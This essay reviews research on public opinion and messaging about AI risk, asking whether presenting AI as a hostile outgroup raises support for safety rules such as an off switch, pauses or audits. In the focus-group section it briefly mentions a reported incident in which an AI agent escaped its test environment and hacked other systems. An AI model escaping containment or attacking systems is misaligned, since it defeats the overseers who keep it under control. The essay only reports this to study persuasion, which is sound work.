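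Ceiling effects can't explain everything, because most people in the petition experiment weren't willing to sign anything at first, so the pessimistic statement had plenty of room to change their minds. Support for stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety also had room to grow, since 70% of Americans didn't choose that option.

Distrust of government is another common explanation, since someone might fear AI and still doubt that politicians would regulate it well. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party was better at it. But about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

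Lundgren and Tallberg's results also count against a simple version of this explanation. In the seven countries they studied, people who trusted their government were not clearly more supportive of regulating AI than people who didn't. Trust mattered more for who people thought should regulate it. Those who trusted their government had a stronger preference for governments over technology firms.

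Distrust may therefore affect which rules people accept more than whether they want any. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A frightening message might raise support more for a measure that puts independent experts in charge than for one that relies on politicians or on the companies' promises, but none of these experiments tested that.

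Some people may also feel that nothing they do will help. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about its poll. He expects driverless trucks to take jobs, possibly including his. He brought up *The Terminator*, apparently seriously, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview can't show how common this view is, but it does show that someone can fear a realistic harm and picture AI as a robot enemy without seeing any use in political action. A message that makes machines sound unstoppable could encourage this attitude.

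The best explanation for the weakest results is probably that the policies didn't match the threat. An assistant that switches itself on is no reason to ban "AI-enhanced humans", so a person could find Corion alarming and still consider such a ban irrelevant. In the petition experiment, a warning about jobs did raise support for a robot tax compared with an optimistic message, and the tax is a fairly direct response to machines that replace workers.

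If this is right, the effect of an outgroup message will depend on which remedy people are considering. "They will slip out of our control" is an obvious argument for an off switch, and perhaps for a halt. It is a less obvious argument for incident reporting or independent audits because, like the rival-group version of the Medicare news, it doesn't mention the company.

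## Do messages about companies, jobs or children persuade better than messages about machines?

If people support rules that clearly address the threat they have in mind, campaigners might win more support by talking about layoffs or unsafe products than by presenting machines as a rival group. Americans who compared messages side by side preferred those about jobs and children to those about human extinction. It is less certain that such messages change more minds, and nobody appears to have tested them against one that presents AI as an outgroup.

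### What people say would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would mobilise the public. They want policies that reduce the risk of catastrophe but doubt that talk of extinction can build a movement for those policies. They hope that anger about more immediate harms will lead to safety testing, audits and liability laws, which would also limit larger dangers.

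Researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (danger to humanity's survival). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

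Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the theme seemed to matter more than the exact words. Wording mattered more for mental health, where one message lowered the average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

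This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), enough to rank them reliably. But the scores are only relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The study also had no control group that read no messages. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

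People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's warning about jobs did not measurably increase people's willingness to sign. Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues may explain this, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The ranking may partly reflect what people already worry about, since people in an earlier survey considered several problems, including unemployment, more important than AI.

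The six themes also differ in the harm they describe, not in whom they blame for it. A message about jobs can blame machines ("AI is coming for your job") or an employer ("Your boss wants to replace you with AI"). A message about extinction can likewise blame AI systems or the firms that build them. The test can therefore help a campaigner choose which harm to mention, but not whether to present AI as an outgroup.

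### Making catastrophe believable

A warning about losing control of AI was also less persuasive than other messages in Britain. For Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 2,911 adults listened to recordings of five messages in November and December 2025, moving a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. The message about keeping AI under human control scored 53.9 after ten seconds, when the other four all scored above 61. By the end it had risen to 66.1, still the lowest of the five.

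It did better when people rated the messages again after hearing them in full. In those later ratings, a message about innovation and growth came last. But in focus groups in April 2026, some participants dismissed the danger altogether, including one who said of an out-of-control AI that "you can just turn it off".

A real example may be more convincing than a forecast. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the research firm held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August. In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

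Between the rounds, details emerged about an AI agent that had escaped from its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings in its script with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive, and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

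People can be alarmed by something that has already happened without trusting a company head. This account was also about a machine acting on its own, so a message can be about machines and still persuade people. But the account described one system's behaviour, which it could do without presenting AI as a hostile group.

The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The incident could therefore explain all or only part of the improvement.

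Even so, the result is a reason to treat the older tests with caution. Americans ranked existential risk last in October 2025, and Britons heard the five messages soon afterwards. Both tests came before the best-known incidents of 2026. People who then thought of an escaping AI as a film plot might now answer differently.

In the first round, the claim that AI is making people "dumber" failed because users didn't think it was true of them, although they worried about children. In the second round, "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, and slightly more so with liberals.

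People can agree that AI is dehumanizing without admitting that they themselves have declined. The claim describes a symbolic threat to humans in general, so its success is weak evidence that such threats can persuade. However, people have long called factories and call centres dehumanizing too, so the claim is close to outgroup framing but doesn't require a rival group.

### When a harm changes support for rules

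The first-round groups supported six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- Government tests of AI systems for risks
- A duty on AI companies to report incidents
- An off switch that companies could use in a crisis
- Stronger export controls on AI chips
- Freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- More say for citizens over data centres

A frightening message about machines may be unnecessary for people like these. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. So a campaigner could gain more support by describing a specific measure well than by making the danger sound worse.

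Where opinion is less settled, the details of a harm can make a difference. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey, begun in 2024, of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Germany, Poland and South Korea. People said how strictly they would regulate AI at work under different scenarios for jobs and profits. They wanted the strictest rules when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

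The scenarios changed opinion across the political spectrum. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but supporters of the radical right were as sensitive to the effects on jobs as anyone else.

People in these scenarios seem to have weighed the lost jobs against any economic gain. Anger at companies can't easily explain the results, because people who mainly resented firms that get rich by replacing workers should have wanted the strictest rules when layoffs raised profits, and they didn't. An outgroup message leaves out the gains, which may make it less convincing to someone who weighs both. But the scenarios were only about work, so they can't show whether warnings about job losses persuade people better than warnings about a loss of control.

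*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about the environmental costs of AI, a harm that has even less to do with machines as rivals. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about these costs, such as electricity use, to read about AI's benefits, or to read nothing. The table shows how each group of readers differed from the people who read nothing, on scales from −100 to 100.

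| Outcome | After reading about costs | After reading about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | −10.5 | No clear change |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | No clear change |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Intention to use AI | −9.3 | No clear change |

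The text about costs changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for the rules. Support could have risen further, since people who read nothing averaged 42 out of 100. The rise was significant at the 5% level only because Brodeur and colleagues had decided in advance to test for an increase alone. A test for a change in either direction would have narrowly missed that level. The warnings in the mock news articles about AI in 2024 also affected opinions of the technology much more than opinions about regulating it.

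The effect on subsidies may be large because the message closely matched the policy. The text about benefits described technology that saves energy in buildings, and the subsidy was for the same kind of technology. This supports the idea that a message works best when it leads directly to the proposed remedy.

Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference. That is compatible with Engagious's finding about company heads, who have a stake in the technology and whom many people distrust.

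### Blaming billionaires

Diffusion advises campaigners to blame "US tech billionaires" and never to describe AI itself as acting. It mainly argues that hostility to billionaires unites supporters of the left-wing Green Party with supporters of the right-wing populist Reform UK.

This argument rests on a single question, which asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and encouraging "business and engineers to drive growth". Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second. Most Green (90%), Labour (62%) and Reform (55%) voters chose the first, while Conservatives were almost evenly divided.

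YouGov collected the survey responses, and the researchers weighted them to match the adult population. Daniel Stone, Diffusion's executive director, wrote in *The UK AI Compass* (2026) that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced the findings. *UK AI Compass*, a Diffusion web page promoting the study, names the Minderoo Foundation as a partner.

But the question doesn't test a message about AI. Everyone chose between the same two statements, so there was no comparison group. Neither statement as quoted mentions AI, so someone who wants to tax billionaires more heavily could choose the first without having any opinion about AI. The web page nevertheless describes the result as a wish to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", and it gives the Labour figure as 73% rather than 62%.

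A question that didn't present anyone as a villain drew at least as much support. When people chose between trusting AI companies to manage safety and giving the government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, 78% preferred the government powers. The two questions offered different alternatives, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that campaigners need to mention billionaires to win support for oversight.

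The recorded messages are somewhat better evidence. In the most persuasive one, the speaker accused American technology firms of using creative work without consent or payment. It averaged 75.4 after people had heard it in full, and its score rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". A message about an independent regulator came next, at 72.7. Its score rose most when the speaker proposed giving the regulator power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems.

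Diffusion concludes that a good message identifies who is responsible, what harm they do and what should happen instead. That is plausible, but the five messages also differed in topic, tone and proposed policy. People may have liked the first one because they want artists to be paid.

One message said that "global corporations" wanted to replace British workers with AI and keep the profits. At that passage, scores fell below the neutral 50 in two of the six groups into which the researchers had sorted the public. Diffusion interprets the drop as disapproval of the corporations. But listeners were supposed to use the slider to rate persuasiveness, so those in the two groups may have found the accusation unconvincing.

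Diffusion also set two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about a "takeover", against an argument for innovation. Both beat it, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. One of these groups, about a fifth of the population, is the most likely to describe AI in terms of science fiction, such as robots running the world. Messages about a machine adversary may work better on these people than on the public as a whole.

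### Data centres on the ballot

Votes are a tougher test than ratings because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. By CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), voters sided against data centres on nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

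These are realistic threats, but they come from a building and its owner rather than from a rival intelligence. The measures also offered an obvious remedy, since a town that doesn't want a data centre can restrict its construction. People could support the measures without believing anything about what future AI systems might do.

The results of local ballot measures on data centres can't show that messages about household bills work better than messages about machines. Nobody randomly assigned towns to different campaigns, and such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents already object. Some voters may also have used a local measure to vote against AI in general. Rejecting a data centre also doesn't show that a town supports safety testing.

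AI seems to have mattered less elsewhere in the elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. So topics that do well in message tests didn't make AI a deciding issue for most voters. They may still have helped some candidates, since groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

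### Whether companies are an outgroup too

The people who run AI companies can be an outgroup in the ordinary sense, and many people already talk about them as one. A participant in one of the British focus groups, asked who would benefit from AI, answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." In the survey, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% expected it to benefit working and middle-class people. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its supporters use the same division.

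Intergroup threat theory fits companies better than it fits machines. Companies can pose a realistic threat by cutting jobs and a symbolic threat by promoting different values. A grandmother in Birmingham, for example, complained that AI systems "are created in an American way with their own values". Unlike software, companies can also respond to hostility by lobbying against a rule or accepting it.

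Safety rules bind companies, so blaming companies should also lead people more directly to support such rules, but the evidence that it does is thin. Diffusion analysed how 48 people in its focus groups reasoned. Those who talked about the rich and powerful tended to believe that governments could still act, while those who talked about ChatGPT, robots and machines overtaking us were more often resigned.

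That is the basis for its advice never to say that AI is taking people's jobs. But only nine of the 48 participants counted as resigned, and the classification relied mainly on one researcher's judgement. Resignation could also lead people to talk about the machines, since those who have given up on politics may see little point in discussing who is responsible.

Naming a human adversary can also increase support for policies that have little to do with safety, such as building more AI. In a randomised part of the British survey, respondents rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. Some saw only that question, others saw it with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and a third group saw a version that mentioned China. The American version raised the share who answered "extremely" or "very important" from 53% to 63%. With more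 than 900 people per version, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Messages about jobs and children have a similar limitation. They lead most naturally to retraining, a robot tax, age checks or parental controls, and a company could accept all of these and still lose control of an AI system. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that broader rules will follow, as environmental policy grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy, but they admit that campaigns could stop at shallow measures.

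Campaigners who want an off switch or a duty to report incidents therefore have a reason to mention both the machine and its maker, as Coker's headline on the Medicare hack did. The machine's behaviour explains why the rule is needed.

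## When does the frame backfire?

A message backfires when people who hear it support the speaker's preferred policy less than people who don't. Suppose a speaker wants AI companies to pause development, and 48% of a control group agree. The speech backfired if only 42% of its audience agree, whereas it had no effect if 48% do.

Whether a message backfires therefore depends on what the speaker wants. A speech that makes people want their own country to build powerful AI first hurts the case of someone who wants a pause but helps a weapons manufacturer. A message can also reduce support for a measure that is already popular. Because 86% of likely voters already want an off switch, a message can raise support for one by at most 14 points but could lower it by much more.

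Outgroup framing could backfire in four ways. Listeners could respond to their fear by backing a race with another country, lose hope, divide along party lines or start to sympathise with the machines. No experiment on AI appears to have shown the full sequence from framing to any of these outcomes. Experiments have confirmed parts of the sequence for international rivalry and for sympathy, while the evidence for hopelessness and party division comes from health campaigns and surveys.

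### A race with another country

Outgroup framing makes AI frightening partly by making it sound powerful. A listener who believes AI is that powerful may conclude that whoever owns it will dominate everyone else, and that another country will build it whatever happens at home. The listener is then thinking of "we" as a nation, when the speaker meant humanity, and the safest course seems to be for that nation to own AI first.

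American businessmen have made this argument openly. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also cites an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. The idea of a race may have influenced China too. Its government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) mentions scholars who think talk of a security race shapes Chinese regulation.

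The public is more divided. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. In a question that, as reported, named no rival country, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. But Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping the lead.

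The Politico poll suggests that some people both fear AI and want to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't show that the fear causes the desire to race. Respondents may have wanted to stay ahead of China long before they worried about extinction, and the two questions differed in more than the mention of falling behind.

Other polls have found majorities for caution even when the question mentions China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favoured a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, though the word "careful" is easy to agree with. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China leading weakened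 support for restrictions, but rapid development remained a minority position. Mentioning China therefore seems to reduce support for restrictions without producing a majority for rapid development.

#### Risk and military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated four risks of AI: unemployment, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and a threat to humanity's existence.

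The researchers expected people who saw more risk to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were slightly more supportive. Each extra point on the 7-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, after adjustment for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other characteristics. An extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more. The association with risk held even for the system that kills without human intervention, the least popular use in every country.

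Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful and expect other states to build it may see military AI as necessary. They also suggest that a high risk rating may just mean that someone considers AI important. Some people may also give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about. This would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more, another result the researchers hadn't expected.

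The survey measured everything at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Its questions were also about armies rather than safety policy. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who saw AI as a risk were more in favor of regulating it. Someone who fears AI could, without contradiction, want both strict rules for companies and better weapons for the army.

#### What experiments have shown about rivals

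Experiments show more clearly that news about other countries can increase support for military AI. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves. Support rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons. Allies don't threaten the United States, so some people may have disliked being left behind or taken other countries' behaviour as permission. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

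A Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025 found a similar pattern, though it did not randomly assign respondents. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons in general, and 53% supported it if another country was developing them.

The kind of enemy seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which people read about either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the opponent. Which opponent they read about made no significant difference to their support for autonomous weapons.

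A warning about the race itself may work in the opposite direction. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles:

- An official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
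- The same warning came with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report, describes an experiment with three articles. The one with Musk's warning led to 27% lower agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, while the nationalist article and the one with Hawking's warning had little effect. Perhaps the nationalist article did little because all the participants had just read about an arms race. But the Hawking article described the same danger as the Musk one, so it is hard to say why only one of them worked. The experiment offers some hope that campaigners can discourage a race by warning about the race itself, though it is old and only one of its two warnings had an effect.

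People may also direct their hostility at foreign AI and spare their own country's. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a set of studies that the University of Hong Kong put online, examined this through a survey experiment and an analysis of social media discussions. In the experiment, nationalist messages about a technological threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. On social media, people carried over stories of victimhood from a domestic hardware company under sanctions to the foreign AI system, but they discussed a domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride.

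A listener with that kind of pride might agree that "the machines" are dangerous but make an exception for those built at home. However, the messages in the Hong Kong experiment were about a foreign threat, not machines in general. People can also dislike a foreign chatbot without wanting domestic companies to develop AI faster.

These experiments support the second half of the route, in which a foreign competitor makes people keener on their own country's AI. So does the British survey in which mentioning the United States increased support for developing AI at home. Nobody appears to have tested the first half, in which hostility to machines leads people to worry about a competitor. Researchers could test it by describing the same incident to everyone, presenting AI as a rival group to some people and as a tool to others, then asking about both a pause and a national AI programme.

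### Fear without a remedy

A frightening message can also make people feel helpless. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by communication researcher Kim Witte, introduced the extended parallel process model, which explains how this might happen. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger doesn't worry them, they ignore the message.

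If a danger worries people, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger, as when a smoker decides to quit. Otherwise they try to control their fear, and may deny the danger, avoid the subject or resent the person who brought it up.

With AI, the recommended action is usually a rule, such as a law requiring an off switch. People have to believe both that the switch would work and that voters could get the law passed. This is harder than believing they can quit smoking, because no individual can regulate AI alone. A pause at home may also seem pointless if a rival country such as China carries on.

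Outgroup framing doesn't have to make people feel helpless. A speech could end with "They are cleverer than us, and they will slip out of our control," or with "They could slip out of our control, so ask your senator to vote for a compulsory off switch on Tuesday." Both endings cast machines as "them", but only the second gives listeners something to do. However, a speaker who wants the enemy to sound formidable will be tempted to use the first.

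Research on other dangers gives little reason to expect fear to backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Most of the messages concerned health. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (Cohen's d = 0.29). Messages worked better when they also told people that the recommended action was effective and that they could take it, but those without this reassurance still worked. *Appealing to Fear* identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

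*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a less optimistic conclusion. It used a much smaller set of experiments, which had varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people were confident that they could do something about it. Even this result suggests that fear without a remedy has no effect, rather than the opposite of the intended one. Witte's model therefore better explains why a message about AI might fail than why it might backfire.

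There is little evidence on whether the frame backfires for AI itself. The British focus group member who said of an out-of-control AI that "you can just turn it off" may have been denying the danger to control fear, or may have believed the statement. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described the 17% in the Politico poll who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe us out as part of a fatalistic group. But people with that view could also be the keenest supporters of a pause. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the politician's pessimistic statement didn't make people significantly less willing to sign.

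The idea that outgroup framing backfires by causing despair is therefore an inference from a theory about health messages, and the best evidence on those messages is against the theory. A direct test would describe AI to some people as a rival group and to others as a tool, and tell half the people in each condition that a proposed rule was likely to work.

### When the parties take sides

If one party's politicians adopt a message, supporters of the other party may reject both the message and the policy it promotes. Suppose a Democratic senator's speech about "the machines" raises support for a pause by six points among Democrats and lowers it by six points among Republicans. An experiment that reported only the national average would find almost no effect, even though a bill that needed Republican votes would be harder to pass.

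Sophie Borwein and her colleagues looked for early signs of such a division in a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar answers, they identified four sets of beliefs about who gains and loses from AI. A significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills, according to the abstract of *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*.

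These beliefs followed existing party lines and predicted which policies people wanted. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss, which could include heavy regulation of businesses or bans on some automated systems (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). More optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining or financial assistance.

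A campaigner for a slowdown might be pleased that people who feel threatened want to delay job losses, but one who wants governments to retrain workers might find that a message about machines taking jobs moves people towards bans instead. The survey can't show whether such a message would change which policies people support, because it didn't randomly vary what they believed about AI. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions, but they didn't test this.

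On many safety measures, the parties still largely agree. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of partisan polarization on AI "particularly striking" because Americans are divided on almost everything else. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. The table compares American answers from the Politico poll, broken down by 2024 vote, with answers from the AI Policy Institute survey, broken down by party.

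| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | The Express Tribune |
| AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | The Express Tribune |
| Companies should keep building powerful AI | 28% | 40% | Landymore |
| The most powerful systems need an off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
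| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| The US should restrict exports of AI to its adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |

These results are compatible with Borwein's. People can agree that AI needs an off switch while disagreeing about whether it will lower prices or destroy jobs. The partisan gaps are also larger for a pause than for an off switch, so a message that calls for a pause may be more likely to divide the parties. Republicans support export controls more than Democrats do, and fear of a foreign rival helps campaigners who want those controls.

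The parties could still move apart. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His supporters may follow him. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so a politician from either party could also claim the issue, and the other party's supporters could react against it. Nobody appears to have tested whether an outgroup message provokes this reaction. Researchers could attribute the same text to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, then compare its effects on each party's supporters.

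### Sympathy for the machine

Presenting AI as an enemy means describing it as something with aims of its own, and people may then wonder whether it also has interests that deserve respect. In the largest Corion experiment, describing the assistant as autonomous increased people's moral consideration for AI more than twice as much as it increased perceived harm.

Sympathy for AI makes the frame backfire only if it turns people against the policy. Someone who thinks an AI system deserves respect might object to switching it off, or to a law that treats it purely as property. The Corion experiments offer little evidence that this happens, because neither an AI's autonomy nor its sentience consistently reduced support for bans.

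Sympathy can even be a reason to support a ban. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on research that could create artificial consciousness, because he wanted to prevent artificial suffering. His proposal helped inspire the policy questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Those questions measure support for a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, a ban on AI smarter than humans, and a ban on the data centres that could train it.

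A person who feels sorry for machines might support a ban on sentient AI, which would look like support for strict rules, but oppose shutting down an existing system, which would look like a backfire. If a survey averages answers about several bans into one score, sympathy could raise support for some bans and lower it for others without changing the average much.

Surveys of attitudes to sentient AI can't settle the matter. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) says it "can say little about causality", and it did not systematically vary how its questions were framed. A message that presents AI as a hostile group may also arouse less sympathy than Corion and its unfair boss did.

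An off switch would be a good policy for testing this. It is popular enough that support could drop a lot, and it directly sets human safety against any interest people think a machine has in staying on.

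## Does a machine adversary bring people together or divide them?

Describing AI as a rival to humans could affect how people treat each other, as well as which AI rules they support. A shared rival might make differences of race, religion and nationality seem less important. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI might turn on each other. Psychologists have a theory that predicts each outcome, and experiments seem to support both.

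According to the common ingroup identity model, people treat members of another group better once they see both groups as part of a larger one. For example, Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood, and a robot's presence could remind them of that. The model therefore predicts that a nonhuman outgroup will make the differences between humans seem smaller.

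Realistic group conflict theory predicts instead that a machine adversary will divide people, because it holds that groups become hostile when they compete for scarce resources. If machines take half the jobs in a town, locals and immigrants have to compete with each other for the rest, even though the machines caused the shortage.

### Reminders of robot workers

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested the two predictions in six studies. They report 3,312 participants, although the samples they describe add up to about 3,000. All six studies looked at prejudice or discrimination against human groups, such as immigrants and people of another race or religion.

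In Study 1, a survey of 181 people, those who felt more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced on all three measures, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. But before some of the analyses, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their answers. This corrects for people who give high ratings to everything, but it can also create a negative correlation by itself, because anyone who rates robots above their own average must rate something else below it.

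In Study 2, an experiment with 323 people, half read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", which described robots taking more and more human jobs. The others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which said robots would never be able to do most human jobs. People who read the first article named fewer groups they wouldn't want as neighbours (an average of 0.38 out of four, against 0.59) and fewer groups that made them anxious. Both differences had a Cohen's d of 0.22 and were only just significant. Resentment towards immigrants was also lower among these readers (d = 0.19), but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

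Because nobody in Study 2 read a neutral text, the first article may have reduced prejudice or the second may have increased it. Study 3 therefore included a control group that saw no mention of robots. All 599 participants rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, their manager, a politician, a military commander or their child's spouse. Half also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in each role. This half rated the humans 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the control group did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

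However, the robot may have raised the ratings only because it was a worse candidate. A father who has just imagined a robot son-in-law may rate an immigrant higher without feeling any closer to immigrants. An unpopular human candidate might have had the same effect, but the study didn't include one.

Study 4 measured how people divided money, so this explanation is less of a problem there. The 729 participants imagined being the treasurer of a future community and gave bonuses of up to $200 to members shown in photographs. In an all-human community, they gave Black members an average of $4.67 less than white members. When the community also included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller gap between Asian and white members also shrank, but not significantly. The money was imaginary, and the reduction for Black members was about 3% of an average bonus.

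The last two studies tested whether common human identity explains these results. In Study 5, 583 people wrote about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted 12 groups, including Muslims, immigrants and political extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task was so absorbing that it weakened the reminder of robots.

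In Study 6, which used a simpler measure, 607 people chose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to humanity. People who had read about robots felt closer, and they rated other groups 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The results were similar for white, Black and Hispanic Americans. But the text about robots also told people to "consider how you might feel about other humans", which could have prompted the answers the researchers expected.

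Across the studies, reminders of robots reduced prejudice by about d = 0.26. This is fairly good evidence that thinking about robots can make people rate other humans more favourably, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that framing robots as an outgroup has this effect, because most of the reminders didn't present them as opponents. In Study 4, for instance, the robots lived and worked alongside people with roughly equal status.

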